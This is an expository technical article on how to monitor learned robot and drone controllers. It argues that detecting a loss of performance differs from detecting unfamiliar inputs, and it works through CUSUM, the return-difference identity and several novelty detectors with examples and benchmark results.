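# Detecting When a Learned Controller Has Stopped Performing Well, as Distinct from Detecting Unfamiliar Inputs

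## Learned controllers and the ways their environment can change

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions. Engineers train it instead of writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts the rule towards those that earn a higher numerical score. In imitation learning, the program trains the rule to imitate recordings of an expert. Drones, walking robots and experimental cars use such controllers.

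After deployment, a controller's environment can change in ways that ruin its performance or in ways that do no harm. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a procedure outside the controller that reads signals during operation and raises alarms. Much of the research on monitors is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means detecting inputs unlike those seen in training. But the operator of a drone mostly wants to know whether it still flies well enough, and an unfamiliar input is only indirect evidence about that.

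### A drone trained in still air

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained to keep a small four-rotor drone hovering at a fixed point. The controller works from an observation, which here consists of the drone's position, orientation and velocity. Fifty times a second it outputs an action, which is a total thrust and a rate of turn about each of three axes. The state of the system is everything about it that, together with the action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. For a real drone, this includes the wind, the battery charge and the condition of the motors. The observation usually contains less information than the state. The dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action.

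Each step also yields a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. Pan and colleagues make the reward a sum of penalties for distance from the hover point, for movement and rotation, and for commands that depart from the thrust that balances gravity, so the best possible reward is zero. An episode is one run of the task, here three seconds or 150 steps, and its return is the total of its rewards. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. The starting position and the dynamics involve chance, so a controller's performance means its expected return, the average over many episodes.

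The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it by its states, actions, reward function, dynamics and distribution of starting states. A partially observable process adds observations and the function that produces them from states. Researchers call the controller a "policy".

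Pan and colleagues trained their controller in a simulator that modelled only gravity, thrust and rotation, with no wind or air resistance. The training program adjusted the network's weights to increase the return over 300 rounds, each with 100 simulated drones. This took 4.5 million steps in total and about 15 seconds of computing. They mainly study a method that keeps updating the weights in flight, but they also report how the controller performs with fixed weights, which is more common. According to Kirk and colleagues, weights are kept fixed because reinforcement learning often needs too much trial and error to be safe in the real world, and because every update in high-stakes uses would require another expensive round of verification. A controller with fixed weights can still make some adjustments if it has internal memory, because it can respond to what happened earlier in the same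 episode.

The expected return J(π, M) depends on both the controller π and the environment M. Training raises J for the training environment, but a high J there does not guarantee a high J in other environments. Pan and colleagues flew the controller, with its weights fixed, in a more realistic simulator and measured how far from its target it settled. Without any disturbance, the error was 0.128 m. A constant acceleration of 0.5 m/s² along each axis, a crude approximation of a light steady wind, raised it to 0.328 m, and 2 m/s² raised it to 1.228 m.

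Training under varied conditions widens the range of conditions a controller can handle, up to a point. DATT, a rival controller in the same tests, had trained with random disturbances of up to 1 m/s² per axis. It hovered within a centimetre of the target under the small push, but crashed under the large one when it had to fly a circle. More generally, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) state in *OOD-RL-Bench* that training gives no assurance about behaviour outside the training distribution. Safety engineers similarly define an "operational design domain", the conditions for which they have argued that a system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that the safety claims no longer hold outside it.

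Loss of competence can now have an exact meaning. Somebody chooses a reference environment M_ref and a tolerance δ, and the controller has lost competence in a new environment M_new when

J(π, M_new) < J(π, M_ref) − δ.

A change that causes this is harmful, and any other change is harmless. Which changes count as harmful therefore depends on the tolerance. If we use hover error in place of return and the operator accepts half a metre, the small push above is harmless and the large one is harmful. An operator filming through a window might call both harmful. The reference matters too, because a controller that was useless to begin with can show no fall.

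### Four kinds of change

Kirk and colleagues sort changes by the part of the decision process that varies. In their example of a self-driving car, the weather and light change the sensor readings, the city changes the situations the car meets, the road surface changes the dynamics, and the journey changes the reward. The drone can face the same four kinds of change.

Suppose a drone's position sensor develops a steady offset. The air and the motors haven't changed, but the sensor's readings are wrong, so the controller steers the drone to the wrong place. Hodge and colleagues list some mundane causes of such faults: blurred cameras, a sensor mounting that has started to vibrate, and one software module using Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) measured how sensor faults affect performance in LunarLander,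 a simulated spacecraft landing that researchers often use as a test. Their controller's average return was 213.5 in normal conditions, 185.8 with random noise on some sensors, and 124.4 with some sensors stuck at zero.

The situations a controller meets can change while the sensors and physics stay the same. For example, someone might throw the drone into the air upside down when every training episode began with it level. The observations will be unfamiliar, and whether the drone recovers depends on how well the controller generalizes from its training.

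Wind, a worn bearing, a payload or a weak motor changes the dynamics, so the same action in the same position has a different result. Tasim and Sun (2026) point out in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* that the force of the wind rises roughly with the square of its speed relative to the aircraft, so a wind of 12 m/s pushes about sixteen times as hard as one of 3 m/s. Their simulated drone, like most small aircraft, has no airflow sensor. The mismatch between the thrust the controller commands and the resulting motion is evidence of wind, but no single reading contains it.

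In Danesh and Fern's LunarLander tests, changes to the dynamics reduced return more than sensor faults did. Return fell to about 117 in wind and to 81 with altered engine power. This ordering may not hold in general, because Danesh and Fern chose the size of each change and avoided any that would make the craft crash at once. Changed dynamics also do not always hurt performance. *RAPTOR* (2025) reports outdoor tests in which the RAPTOR controller, meant to fly many different drones, coped with wind from a strong fan and with up to 1.2 kg of water bottles. The controller also flew well with four mismatched propellers on one drone, a condition absent from its training.

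Finally, the reward can change. For example, a film crew that used to want the drone exactly on its mark might now want a level camera, and accept some drift to get it. The air, the drone and the readings are the same as in training, and the controller still flies as it did before, but it does badly by the new standard.

Researchers have not studied the four kinds of change equally. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the situations met, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. According to their survey, this is because rearranging or repainting objects in a simulator is easier than rebuilding its physics. One kind of change can also cause another. Wind changes the dynamics, but it may also blow the drone into positions that it never reached in training, which changes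 the situations it meets.

### Monitors and their errors

A monitor for the drone computes a score at each step from a stream of signals, such as sensor readings, commands or distances from the hover point. Its designers run it on normal flights to see which scores are ordinary, then set a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm over a stated period in which nothing has changed. The period is easy to leave out, but it strongly affects the rate. Suppose a monitor has one chance in a thousand of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps. At 50 steps a second, a one-minute flight has 3,000 steps, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. Published figures should be compared with care because authors define the term differently. Danesh and Fern measure the share of normal time steps on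 which an alarm sounds, and got values of around 10%, which they consider too high for practical use. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, uses the reciprocal of the average time until a false alarm.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the first alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay, so either number is hard to interpret without the other. If no alarm comes, Mittag and colleagues record the last step of the episode as the detection time, which in their tests was 334 steps after the change. They therefore count a complete miss as a slow detection when they average the delays.

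A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, with ties counting one half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). If three flights in wind get scores of 5, 7 and 9, and two calm flights get 4 and 6, the windy flight has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The result depends on what the evaluator labels "abnormal". If the label means "the wind was blowing", a high AUROC shows that the monitor detects wind, but not whether it detects the flights that went badly.

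### The cumulative-sum rule

One reading is weak evidence, since even a healthy drone wobbles. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use, it is

g_t = max(0, g_(t-1) + e_t − v − k).

Here e_t is the reading at time t, v is its average under normal conditions, and k is the slack, the margin by which a reading must exceed v before it adds to the total. The total g_t starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. The maximum keeps g_t from going below zero, so a long calm spell cannot offset later high readings and hide a fault.

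The drone's distance from its hover point, e_t, is measured in centimetres once a second, with v = 13, k = 4 and an alarm threshold of 20. The five readings are invented, and a light wind starts at the second reading.

| Second t | Reading e_t | e_t − v − k | Total g_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | −1 | 12 |
| 5 | 27 | 10 | 22 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth second, a detection delay of three seconds. A simpler monitor, triggered by any single reading above 30 cm, would never have sounded. With a threshold of 10, CUSUM would have raised the alarm at the third second, but it would also raise more false alarms on calm days.

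DIDSR's *Methods*, the documentation of a CUSUM monitoring tool, bases the slack on the size of the change the operator wants to catch. It also describes a second total for readings that fall below the average. This second total is the one to use for a quantity like reward, where a drop means worse performance.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under a criterion due to Gary Lorden, as *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts. Among rules with the same average time to a false alarm, none has a shorter average detection delay under the least favourable history before the change. The proof assumes that readings are independent and that their probability distributions are known both before and after the change. Neither assumption holds for a drone, because its position is close to what it was a fiftieth of a second earlier,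 and nobody knows beforehand which motor will weaken or by how much. CUSUM remains a sensible default for drones, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal there.

### Two questions

A learned controller can perform well on unfamiliar inputs and badly on familiar ones, because its performance depends on the dynamics and the reward as well as on the inputs. For example, a drone that steers by camera may hover well over fresh snow that looks unlike anything in its training images. A drone with a weak motor may hover half a metre below its target while every sensor reading looks ordinary, if its training included episodes that started that low.

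The distinction predates most of the work on controllers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set two problems for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories: predicting whether the classifier will get a given example wrong, and telling whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Controllers add a difficulty, because a single action is seldom right or wrong by itself and the return becomes known only as the episode proceeds.

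CUSUM can monitor for either unfamiliar inputs or poor performance, depending on the choice of e_t. The total accumulates evidence of novelty if e_t measures how far each observation lies from the training data, and evidence that the drone is failing at its task if e_t is the hover error, as in the table.

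## Why performance can fall while inputs look familiar

### Expected return and bad luck

A controller has lost competence when its expected return falls by more than the tolerance δ, so a single bad episode does not establish a loss. If gusts crashed the drone in one of every hundred reference flights, they will probably crash it about as often after deployment. The reference level J(π, M_ref) already accounts for those crashes, so one more does not mean that expected return has fallen.

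A long run of poor rewards within one episode can also be weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 10,000 episodes of a fixed controller in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and found that rewards were correlated over hundreds of time steps. A hundred poor steps in a row may therefore reflect a single chance event, and a statistical test that assumes the steps are independent will greatly overstate the evidence.

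Researchers define harm in slightly different ways, which affects when a detector should raise an alarm. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count a set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the controller's expected cost is higher there than in training. Any increase counts, however small. They average this cost over environments, such as the rooms a drone might enter, so one cluttered room does not count as a change if the training rooms were sometimes that cluttered.

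Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow a tolerance, which can be a fixed amount or a percentage of the original error. For conditions that keep drifting, they track the average expected error since deployment, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Under this definition, a long good record delays the point at which a fault counts as harmful. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and a fault raises the error rate by 15 points after 10,000 steps at the original rate. The running average exceeds the limit only after another 5,000 steps. If we instead compare error in the present environment directly with the reference, the controller has lost competence as soon as the fault begins, even if nobody detects it until later.

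### Familiar or novel, harmful or harmless

A change can be harmful or harmless whether the inputs are familiar or novel. Farid and colleagues imagine a drone whose controller is insensitive to colour and lighting. Repainting the rooms would make the camera images new without affecting how well the drone flies. Rooms with many more obstacles than the training rooms would also produce new images, but the drone may well crash more often in them.

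Inputs can also look familiar whether a change is harmless or harmful. A slightly heavier battery alters the drone's dynamics and might make it hover a centimetre lower, but every reading stays ordinary and the difference does no harm. In a harmful case, rewards fell when Greenberg and Mannor changed the gravity, the runner's mass or the control cost in HalfCheetah. The control cost is the part of the reward that penalises effort, so raising it lowers the score without changing anything the runner does or observes.

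Even a perfect detector of novel inputs would handle only half of these cases correctly. It would correctly flag the dense obstacles and not the battery, but it would also raise a false alarm for the new paint and miss the control cost.

### The return-difference identity

An exact formula shows where a fall in return comes from. Let V(s) be the controller's value function in the old environment, which is the expected discounted return it earns there from state s onwards. Now run the same controller in the new environment, with the same distribution of starting states. Call the states it passes through s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and call the reward at step t in the new environment r'_t. Then

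J_new − J_old = E_new [ Σ γ^t ( r'_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) ) ].

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0, and E_new is the average over trajectories in the new environment.

The proof only requires writing out the terms that contain V. Step 0 contributes −V(s_0) + γV(s_1), and step 1 contributes −γV(s_1) + γ²V(s_2). The two terms in V(s_1) cancel. Step 2 cancels the term in V(s_2) in the same way, and so on, which is why mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. After T steps, what remains is

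r'_0 + γr'_1 + … + γ^(T−1) r'_(T−1) + γ^T V(s_T) − V(s_0).

As T grows, γ^T V(s_T) shrinks to zero because γ is below 1 and V is bounded. The discounted rewards sum to J_new on average, and V(s_0) averages to J_old because the starting states have the same distribution in both environments. The same argument works for undiscounted episodes of fixed length if V also depends on the number of steps left.

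The quantity in round brackets is known as the temporal-difference error. In the old environment its average is zero in every state, because the value of a state there equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. (This is the Bellman equation.) In the new environment, the average contribution of a visit to state s is therefore

(new expected reward − old expected reward) + γ × (expected V(s') under the new dynamics − expected V(s') under the old dynamics),

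where s' is the next state.

If the reward is unchanged, changed dynamics affect performance only by changing the expected value of the next state, and only in states the controller reaches and for actions it takes there. A worn motor that would make the drone respond badly to a full-power dive does not reduce performance if the controller never dives. The formula has no term for how unusual s_t is, so the loss can be large in a state the controller has visited a million times and zero in one it has never visited.

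Two results from 2002 are closely related to this identity. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) compares two controllers in one environment and proves what is now called the performance-difference lemma, by adding and subtracting V in the same way. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) compares one controller in two environments. Its "simulation lemma" is an inequality, but later papers also use the name for the exact version, which *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves in full. *Approximate Planning*, a set of lecture notes, presents the two comparisons as versions of one result and adds a third in which both the controller and the environment differ.

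The version of the identity with a different controller covers sensor faults. A drone whose position sensor has an offset takes different actions in the same true state, as if another controller were flying it. The identity still holds because the cancellation does not depend on what produces the drone's actions. If the starting states change, the identity gains one more term, the difference between the new and old averages of V(s_0).

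In practice nobody knows V exactly. Modhe and colleagues tried to train simulators to predict a next state with the right value, even if it is not exactly the right state. Two next states with equal value are then interchangeable, as they are in the identity. But in most of their tests, the method did much worse with out-of-date estimates of V than when they refreshed the estimates during training. A monitor built on the identity would also need good estimates of V.

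### A robot that slips

Suppose a warehouse robot follows a painted lane, and its sensor reports only whether it is on track or off track. The reward is 1 for each step on track and 0 for each step off track, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. When the robot is off track, its controller steers it back with probability 0.5 at each step. On the dry floor where it trained, the robot slips off with probability p = 0.01 per step. Then the floor gets wet, and p rises to 0.10.

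The values of the two states satisfy

V_on = 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) V_on + p V_off]

V_off = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 V_on + 0.5 V_off].

The equation for V_off simplifies to V_off = (9/11) V_on. Substituting this into the equation for V_on gives V_on = 1 / (0.1 + 1.8p/11), which is 9.84 on the dry floor and 8.59 on the wet one. Any controller could earn at most 10, by never slipping.

The share of time on track also falls, from 0.980 to 0.833. In the long run the robot must leave the lane as often as it returns, so the share on track times p equals the share off track times 0.5. The share on track is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + p). Both of the robot's possible readings are still familiar, because it was already off track 2% of the time on the dry floor.

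The identity gives the same drop. An off-track step contributes nothing, because neither the reward nor the chance of recovery has changed there. At an on-track step, a probability of 0.09 has moved from a next state worth 9.839 to one worth 8.050, which contributes 0.9 × 0.09 × (8.050 − 9.839) = −0.1449. The discounted number of on-track steps on the wet floor equals the new return, 8.594, because each such step earns 1. Multiplying this number by the contribution per step gives 8.594 × (−0.1449) = −1.245, which matches 8.594 − 9.839.

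This is a loss of about 13%, which counts as harmful if the operator tolerates only 10%. The score from a single episode doesn't reliably show which floor the robot is on. In a ten-step episode that starts on track, the robot gets a perfect score 39% of the time on the wet floor (0.9^9) and an imperfect score 9% of the time on the dry floor.

### Changes of the same size can do very different harm

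One way to measure a change in dynamics is to add up the absolute changes in the probability of each possible next state. For the wet floor, the probability of the on-track state falls by 0.09 and that of the off-track state rises by 0.09, so the total change is 0.18.

A change of exactly this size can be harmless. Suppose the sensor also shows which half of the lane the robot is in. From anywhere on track, the robot's next position is in the left half with probability 0.54, in the right half with probability 0.45, and off track with probability 0.01. Then the floor settles and slopes the other way, which swaps the probabilities for left and right. The reward is 1 in both halves and the chance of slipping is the same, so the two halves have equal value. The swap therefore changes neither the expected value of the next state nor the return.

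A change of size 0.18 can also do much more harm than the wet floor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the worst case for rewards between 0 and 1. If the reward is unchanged and no state's dynamics change by more than ε, the return can fall by at most

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

Here that comes to 4.48. Their worst case is similar to the warehouse robot example. In that case, a robot on track stays on track forever in the old environment, but in the new one it slips with probability ε/2 per step and never recovers. Its return falls from 10 to 5.52. The wet floor lowers the warehouse robot's return by less because the robot soon gets back on track, so its expected return when off track is still 8.05.

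The standard form of the simulation lemma gives a much weaker limit, γε/(2(1 − γ)²), or 8.1 in this case. A recent proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows why. It starts from the same sum of one-step differences as the identity, then replaces each difference with an upper limit, half the range of V times the size of the change. This discards information about which states gained probability and what they were worth. Lobel and Parr add that the older argument counts the same amount of probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1.

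Finally, suppose the dynamics are the same as on the dry floor but the task changes. The warehouse manager wants the lane kept clear for forklifts, so an on-track step now earns 0 and an off-track step earns 1. The controller still follows the lane, so its return falls from 9.84 to 0.16. Every sequence of readings and actions is exactly as probable as before, so no monitor that uses only these can detect the drop better than chance.

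| Change | Size of the change in dynamics | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope swaps left and right | 0.18 | 9.84 | 9.84 |
| Wet floor | 0.18 | 9.84 | 8.59 |
| Slips without recovery (Lobel and Parr) | 0.18 | 10 | 5.52 |
| Lane must stay clear | 0 | 9.84 | 0.16 |

Kearns and Singh's lemma shows that a controller earns nearly the same return in two environments if all their rewards and transition probabilities are close enough. Evidence that the dynamics and reward have barely changed is therefore evidence against a loss of competence, provided that the sensors and starting situations are also unchanged. A large change in the dynamics may or may not reduce performance.

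### What a longer window can reveal

A monitor can detect the wet floor by counting off-track readings over many steps, but not by scoring one reading at a time. In 100 steps, the robot is off track for about 2 on the dry floor and about 17 on the wet floor. Allowing for the correlation between neighbouring steps, the standard deviations of these counts are about 2.4 and 5.7, so a threshold of around 8 would classify most 100-step windows correctly.

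A controller's long-run average reward is the average of the rewards earned by each combination of observation and action, weighted by how often that combination occurs. If the reward rule stays the same and depends only on what the controller observes and does, the average can fall only if some of these frequencies change. Such a fall must therefore be detectable in the observations and actions, given a long enough window. When performance falls while the inputs look familiar, they often look familiar only when examined one at a time.

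There are two exceptions. The reward rule may have changed, as with the forklifts, or the reward may depend on something the sensors don't detect, such as water damage to the robot's cargo.

A longer window also takes longer to fill, which delays detection, and the monitor still detects changes whether or not they are harmful. For example, a window of a few hundred steps would reveal that the robot now tends to drive in the right half of the lane, even though this does no harm.

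In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, windows helped with some faults much more than others. In one test they shuffled the values of some LunarLander sensors over time, which kept each sensor's overall distribution but broke its relationship to the other sensors and to the order of events. A monitor that computes statistics over a rolling window separated these readings from normal ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). In another test they replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed reading is an ordinary reading, and the same monitor scored only 0.533, close to chance. The best of the eight monitors, which used a learned model of the transitions, reached 0.697. However, they delayed the readings in recordings of finished flights, so the controller never acted on old information. If the delay occurred during a flight, the controller would act on the old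 readings, and the resulting behaviour might be easier to detect.

Changed dynamics also often lead to novel states later, because a controller's actions help determine its future inputs. When Mittag and colleagues made an engine command stick during live flights, the monitor with the highest AUROC (0.919) only estimated how common each state was in normal flights. It presumably did well because the craft soon drifted into states that are rare in normal flight. On average, its first alarm came 45 steps after the fault began. When they instead exaggerated the craft's motion only at steps where it fired its main engine, no monitor had an AUROC above 0.636.

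A monitor that checks inputs one at a time can therefore catch some harmful changes in dynamics, but only after the machine has reached an unusual state. The warehouse robot might slide into the shelves before the monitor detects anything. If the controller always recovers before that point, as on the wet floor, the monitor may never receive an unfamiliar input.

### The same problem in supervised learning

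A similar problem occurs in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict a label, such as a diagnosis, from an input, such as a list of symptoms. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients. In a concept shift, the relation changes, so the same symptoms now indicate a different disease. In a label shift, some diseases become more common, but each disease causes the same symptoms as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that real changes often mix these types. An epidemic changes how common a disease is, and mutations or partly effective vaccines can change its symptoms at the same time.

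Podkopaev and Ramdas also show that a shift can be large and harmless. In one of their constructed examples, the share of cases in one class drops from 70% to 30%, but the two classes form well-separated clusters, so a classifier that could tell them apart still can. In another, the inputs start evenly spread over a square and then concentrate towards one corner. The rule that assigns labels stays the same, so a model that has learned it well will still do well. They therefore consider the difference between harmful and benign shifts more important than the difference between covariate and label shift for deciding when to raise an alarm.

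For a controller, new surroundings resemble a covariate shift, while changed dynamics and changed rewards resemble a concept shift, because the same action in the same situation now has a different result or value. But concept shift is harder to detect for a classifier. If the inputs keep their old distribution, they cannot reveal that the right answers have changed, however many the monitor sees. The monitor needs labels, which may come late or never. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that it is often impossible to calculate a deployed model's accuracy without labels.

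A controller's action helps produce its next observation, whereas a diagnosis program usually has no influence on which patient comes next. The controller's next observation works like a label that arrives one step later, because it shows what the action did. A monitor can compare it with what the old dynamics would have produced, even if the states before and after the action are both familiar. But many robots have no instrument that measures how well the task is going, so in those robots a changed reward is as hard to detect as a concept shift without labels.

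## What input-novelty detectors measure and what they miss

An input-novelty detector learns from normal operation which observations are usual, then gives each new observation a score that should be high if it is unusual. There are several ways to compute the score, but all of them use only the controller's observations and, in some detectors, its fixed weights. A change that produces only common observations, like the drone's weak motor, therefore gets ordinary scores, however much harm it does. Each detector also misses some changes that do alter the observations.

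### Distance from the training mean

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reading lies from the training average, allowing for how the readings normally vary together. An engineer computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of a feature vector x over normal data. The vector may hold the observation alone or the observation and the action. The score is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For example, a drone tilts to move sideways, so its tilt and sideways speed rise and fall together. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1 after scaling, with a correlation of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 4.2 for a tilt of 2 with a speed of 2, but 80 for a tilt of 2 with a speed of −2, although both points are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. A threshold of 5.99, which flags 5% of ordinary readings if they follow a normal distribution, would pass the first point and flag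 the second.

The method assumes that normal data form a roughly elliptical cloud around their mean. If a drone spent its whole training circling a tower, its mean position is at the tower, so the position score is lowest when the drone is about to hit the tower.

The vector x can also come from inside the controller. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) took it from the last layer before the output in controllers that play Atari video games. They fitted a separate mean and covariance for each action and used the smallest resulting distance as the score. Half the frames in each test set were abnormal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

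With the controller for the game Breakout, the standard version of the detector was right 50.4% of the time when the abnormal frames came from another game, Asterix. A robust version, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data, was right 90.6% of the time, but only 46.4% with the Asterix controller and frames from Space Invaders. The standard version reached 88.3% on Breakout frames with tiny alterations designed to push the controller towards its least likely action. It probably did better on these because such alterations work by changing the controller's internal features, whereas a frame from another game may happen to produce ordinary features.

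In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in image classifiers. They trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on its features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

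A novelty detector that reads the controller's own features can avoid some false alarms about competence. If a drone's controller ignores colour, for example, repainted walls barely change its features, so the detector raises no alarm. But the features may also leave out something that never mattered in training and matters now, such as a glass door, and the detector can then miss it.

### Density and reconstruction

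A density estimate can handle the circling drone. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at each training observation and averages the bumps, so the result is high where training data were common. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of this height. Very wide bumps make the empty middle of the circle look familiar, while very narrow ones make ordinary readings look rare if they fall between training points. The estimate also gets worse as each observation includes more sensor readings. The score is lowest in the most common states, so a delivery robot that jams at the charging dock where it spent most of its training gets a very low score, and the detector misses the failure.

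Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the density of normal data shows how common a reading was in training, while the best detector would compare this with how common the reading is among abnormal cases. In one of their examples, normal readings have mean 0, abnormal ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal readings rates −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below zero rates higher readings as more suspicious, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible here. So a more accurate model of normal data can be a worse detector, and nobody can choose the best one without knowing what the abnormal readings will look like.

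Reconstruction error is a novelty score that doesn't require estimating a density. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Its designers train it only on normal data and use the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version as the score. They hope it will rebuild unfamiliar observations badly, but Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder can rebuild some of them well. For example, one trained on cluttered rooms might easily rebuild an empty corridor.

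A detector can also compress an observation before measuring its distance from normal ones. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) applies this method to a simulated particle accelerator in which a controller with fixed weights sets the strengths of 22 magnets. Each observation is a profile of 16,000 numbers describing the beam's width and slope along the machine. An autoencoder trained on 680,000 profiles compresses each one to three numbers, and the score is the Mahalanobis distance of those three numbers from their normal values.

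Saxena and Scheinker then moved one magnet by up to a metre, which changes the dynamics. The monitor has no direct reading of the magnet's position, but both the distance and the reconstruction error rose as the magnet moved, because the beam became jagged and spread towards the pipe wall. A novelty detector was useful here because the change in dynamics was both visible in the observations and harmful. It could miss a magnet fault that produced a poor but smooth beam within the range of the training profiles.

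### Disagreement and confidence

An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random samples of the data or different starting weights. Where training data were plentiful, the networks should agree, and where data were scarce they have more freedom to differ. The score is the variance of their outputs,

(1/M) Σ ‖ŷ_m − ȳ‖²,

where ŷ_m is the output of network m and ȳ is the average of all M outputs. The networks may estimate the value of each action, for example, or predict the next state.

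Even when the networks in an ensemble predict the next state, their disagreement score does not use the next state that actually follows. If a familiar observation and action now lead to a new result, the networks will all still predict the old one, so the score stays low even though they are all wrong.

More data can also make disagreement less useful. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on increasing amounts of data, fitting a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, which is similar to using an ensemble. As the data grew, the range narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of a single network. A large training set reduces uncertainty about the right answer within the task, but the network may still be confident about inputs that don't belong to the task.

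Some controllers output a probability for each action instead of a single command, and a monitor can use these probabilities directly. The entropy of the output is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. With four actions, H is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Training usually makes a controller more decisive in the situations it meets, so high entropy might indicate an unfamiliar one.

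In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020), Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. They trained each controller on four levels and kept the 8 out of 40 that reached the maximum return. The entropy of these controllers separated new levels from training levels with a median AUROC of 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 of an autoencoder. The same controllers had reached 0.74 after their first training update, when they could hardly play. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that early features describe the general scene, and that later training narrows them to what helps the controller win.

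A controller's entropy can also be high in a familiar situation. A drone that meets a tree head-on may assign equal probability to passing on the left and on the right, which gives high entropy although either choice is safe. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that networks' predictions were often uncertain for photographs containing several objects, even though the photographs came from the same collection as the training data. Conversely, entropy is low whenever an unfamiliar input has features that favour one action.

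### A benchmark from 2021

Researchers initially had no common test for input-novelty scores on controllers. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro built one from three simple tasks in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, they changed gravity, the masses, the pole length or the force on the cart to between one tenth and ten times the normal value. They made similar changes to Pendulum, where a motor swings up a rod. In the video game Pong, they added noise, blur or coarse pixels to the images but didn't change the game itself.

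The experiments compared ensembles with two methods that need less computation. Both run one network many times, randomly switching off some of its units (dropout) or its connections (DropConnect). In the best of several trials, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.993 on CartPole with a pole four times the normal length, and 0.910 on Pong with motion blur. On Pendulum, dropout had the highest AUROC, 0.727, compared with 0.619 for the ensemble. Results varied between trials. The ensemble's average on the long pole was 0.883, and DropConnect's five trials under eightfold gravity ranged from 0.693 to 0.992.

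Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first ran the trained controller in every altered version and kept only those in which it failed, so every abnormal case in the benchmark is a harmful change. This makes the scores more relevant to safety, but they do not measure how often a detector would raise an alarm over a change that the controller handles well. A detector that reacts to any new value of gravity would score as well as one that reacts only when the cart drops the pole.

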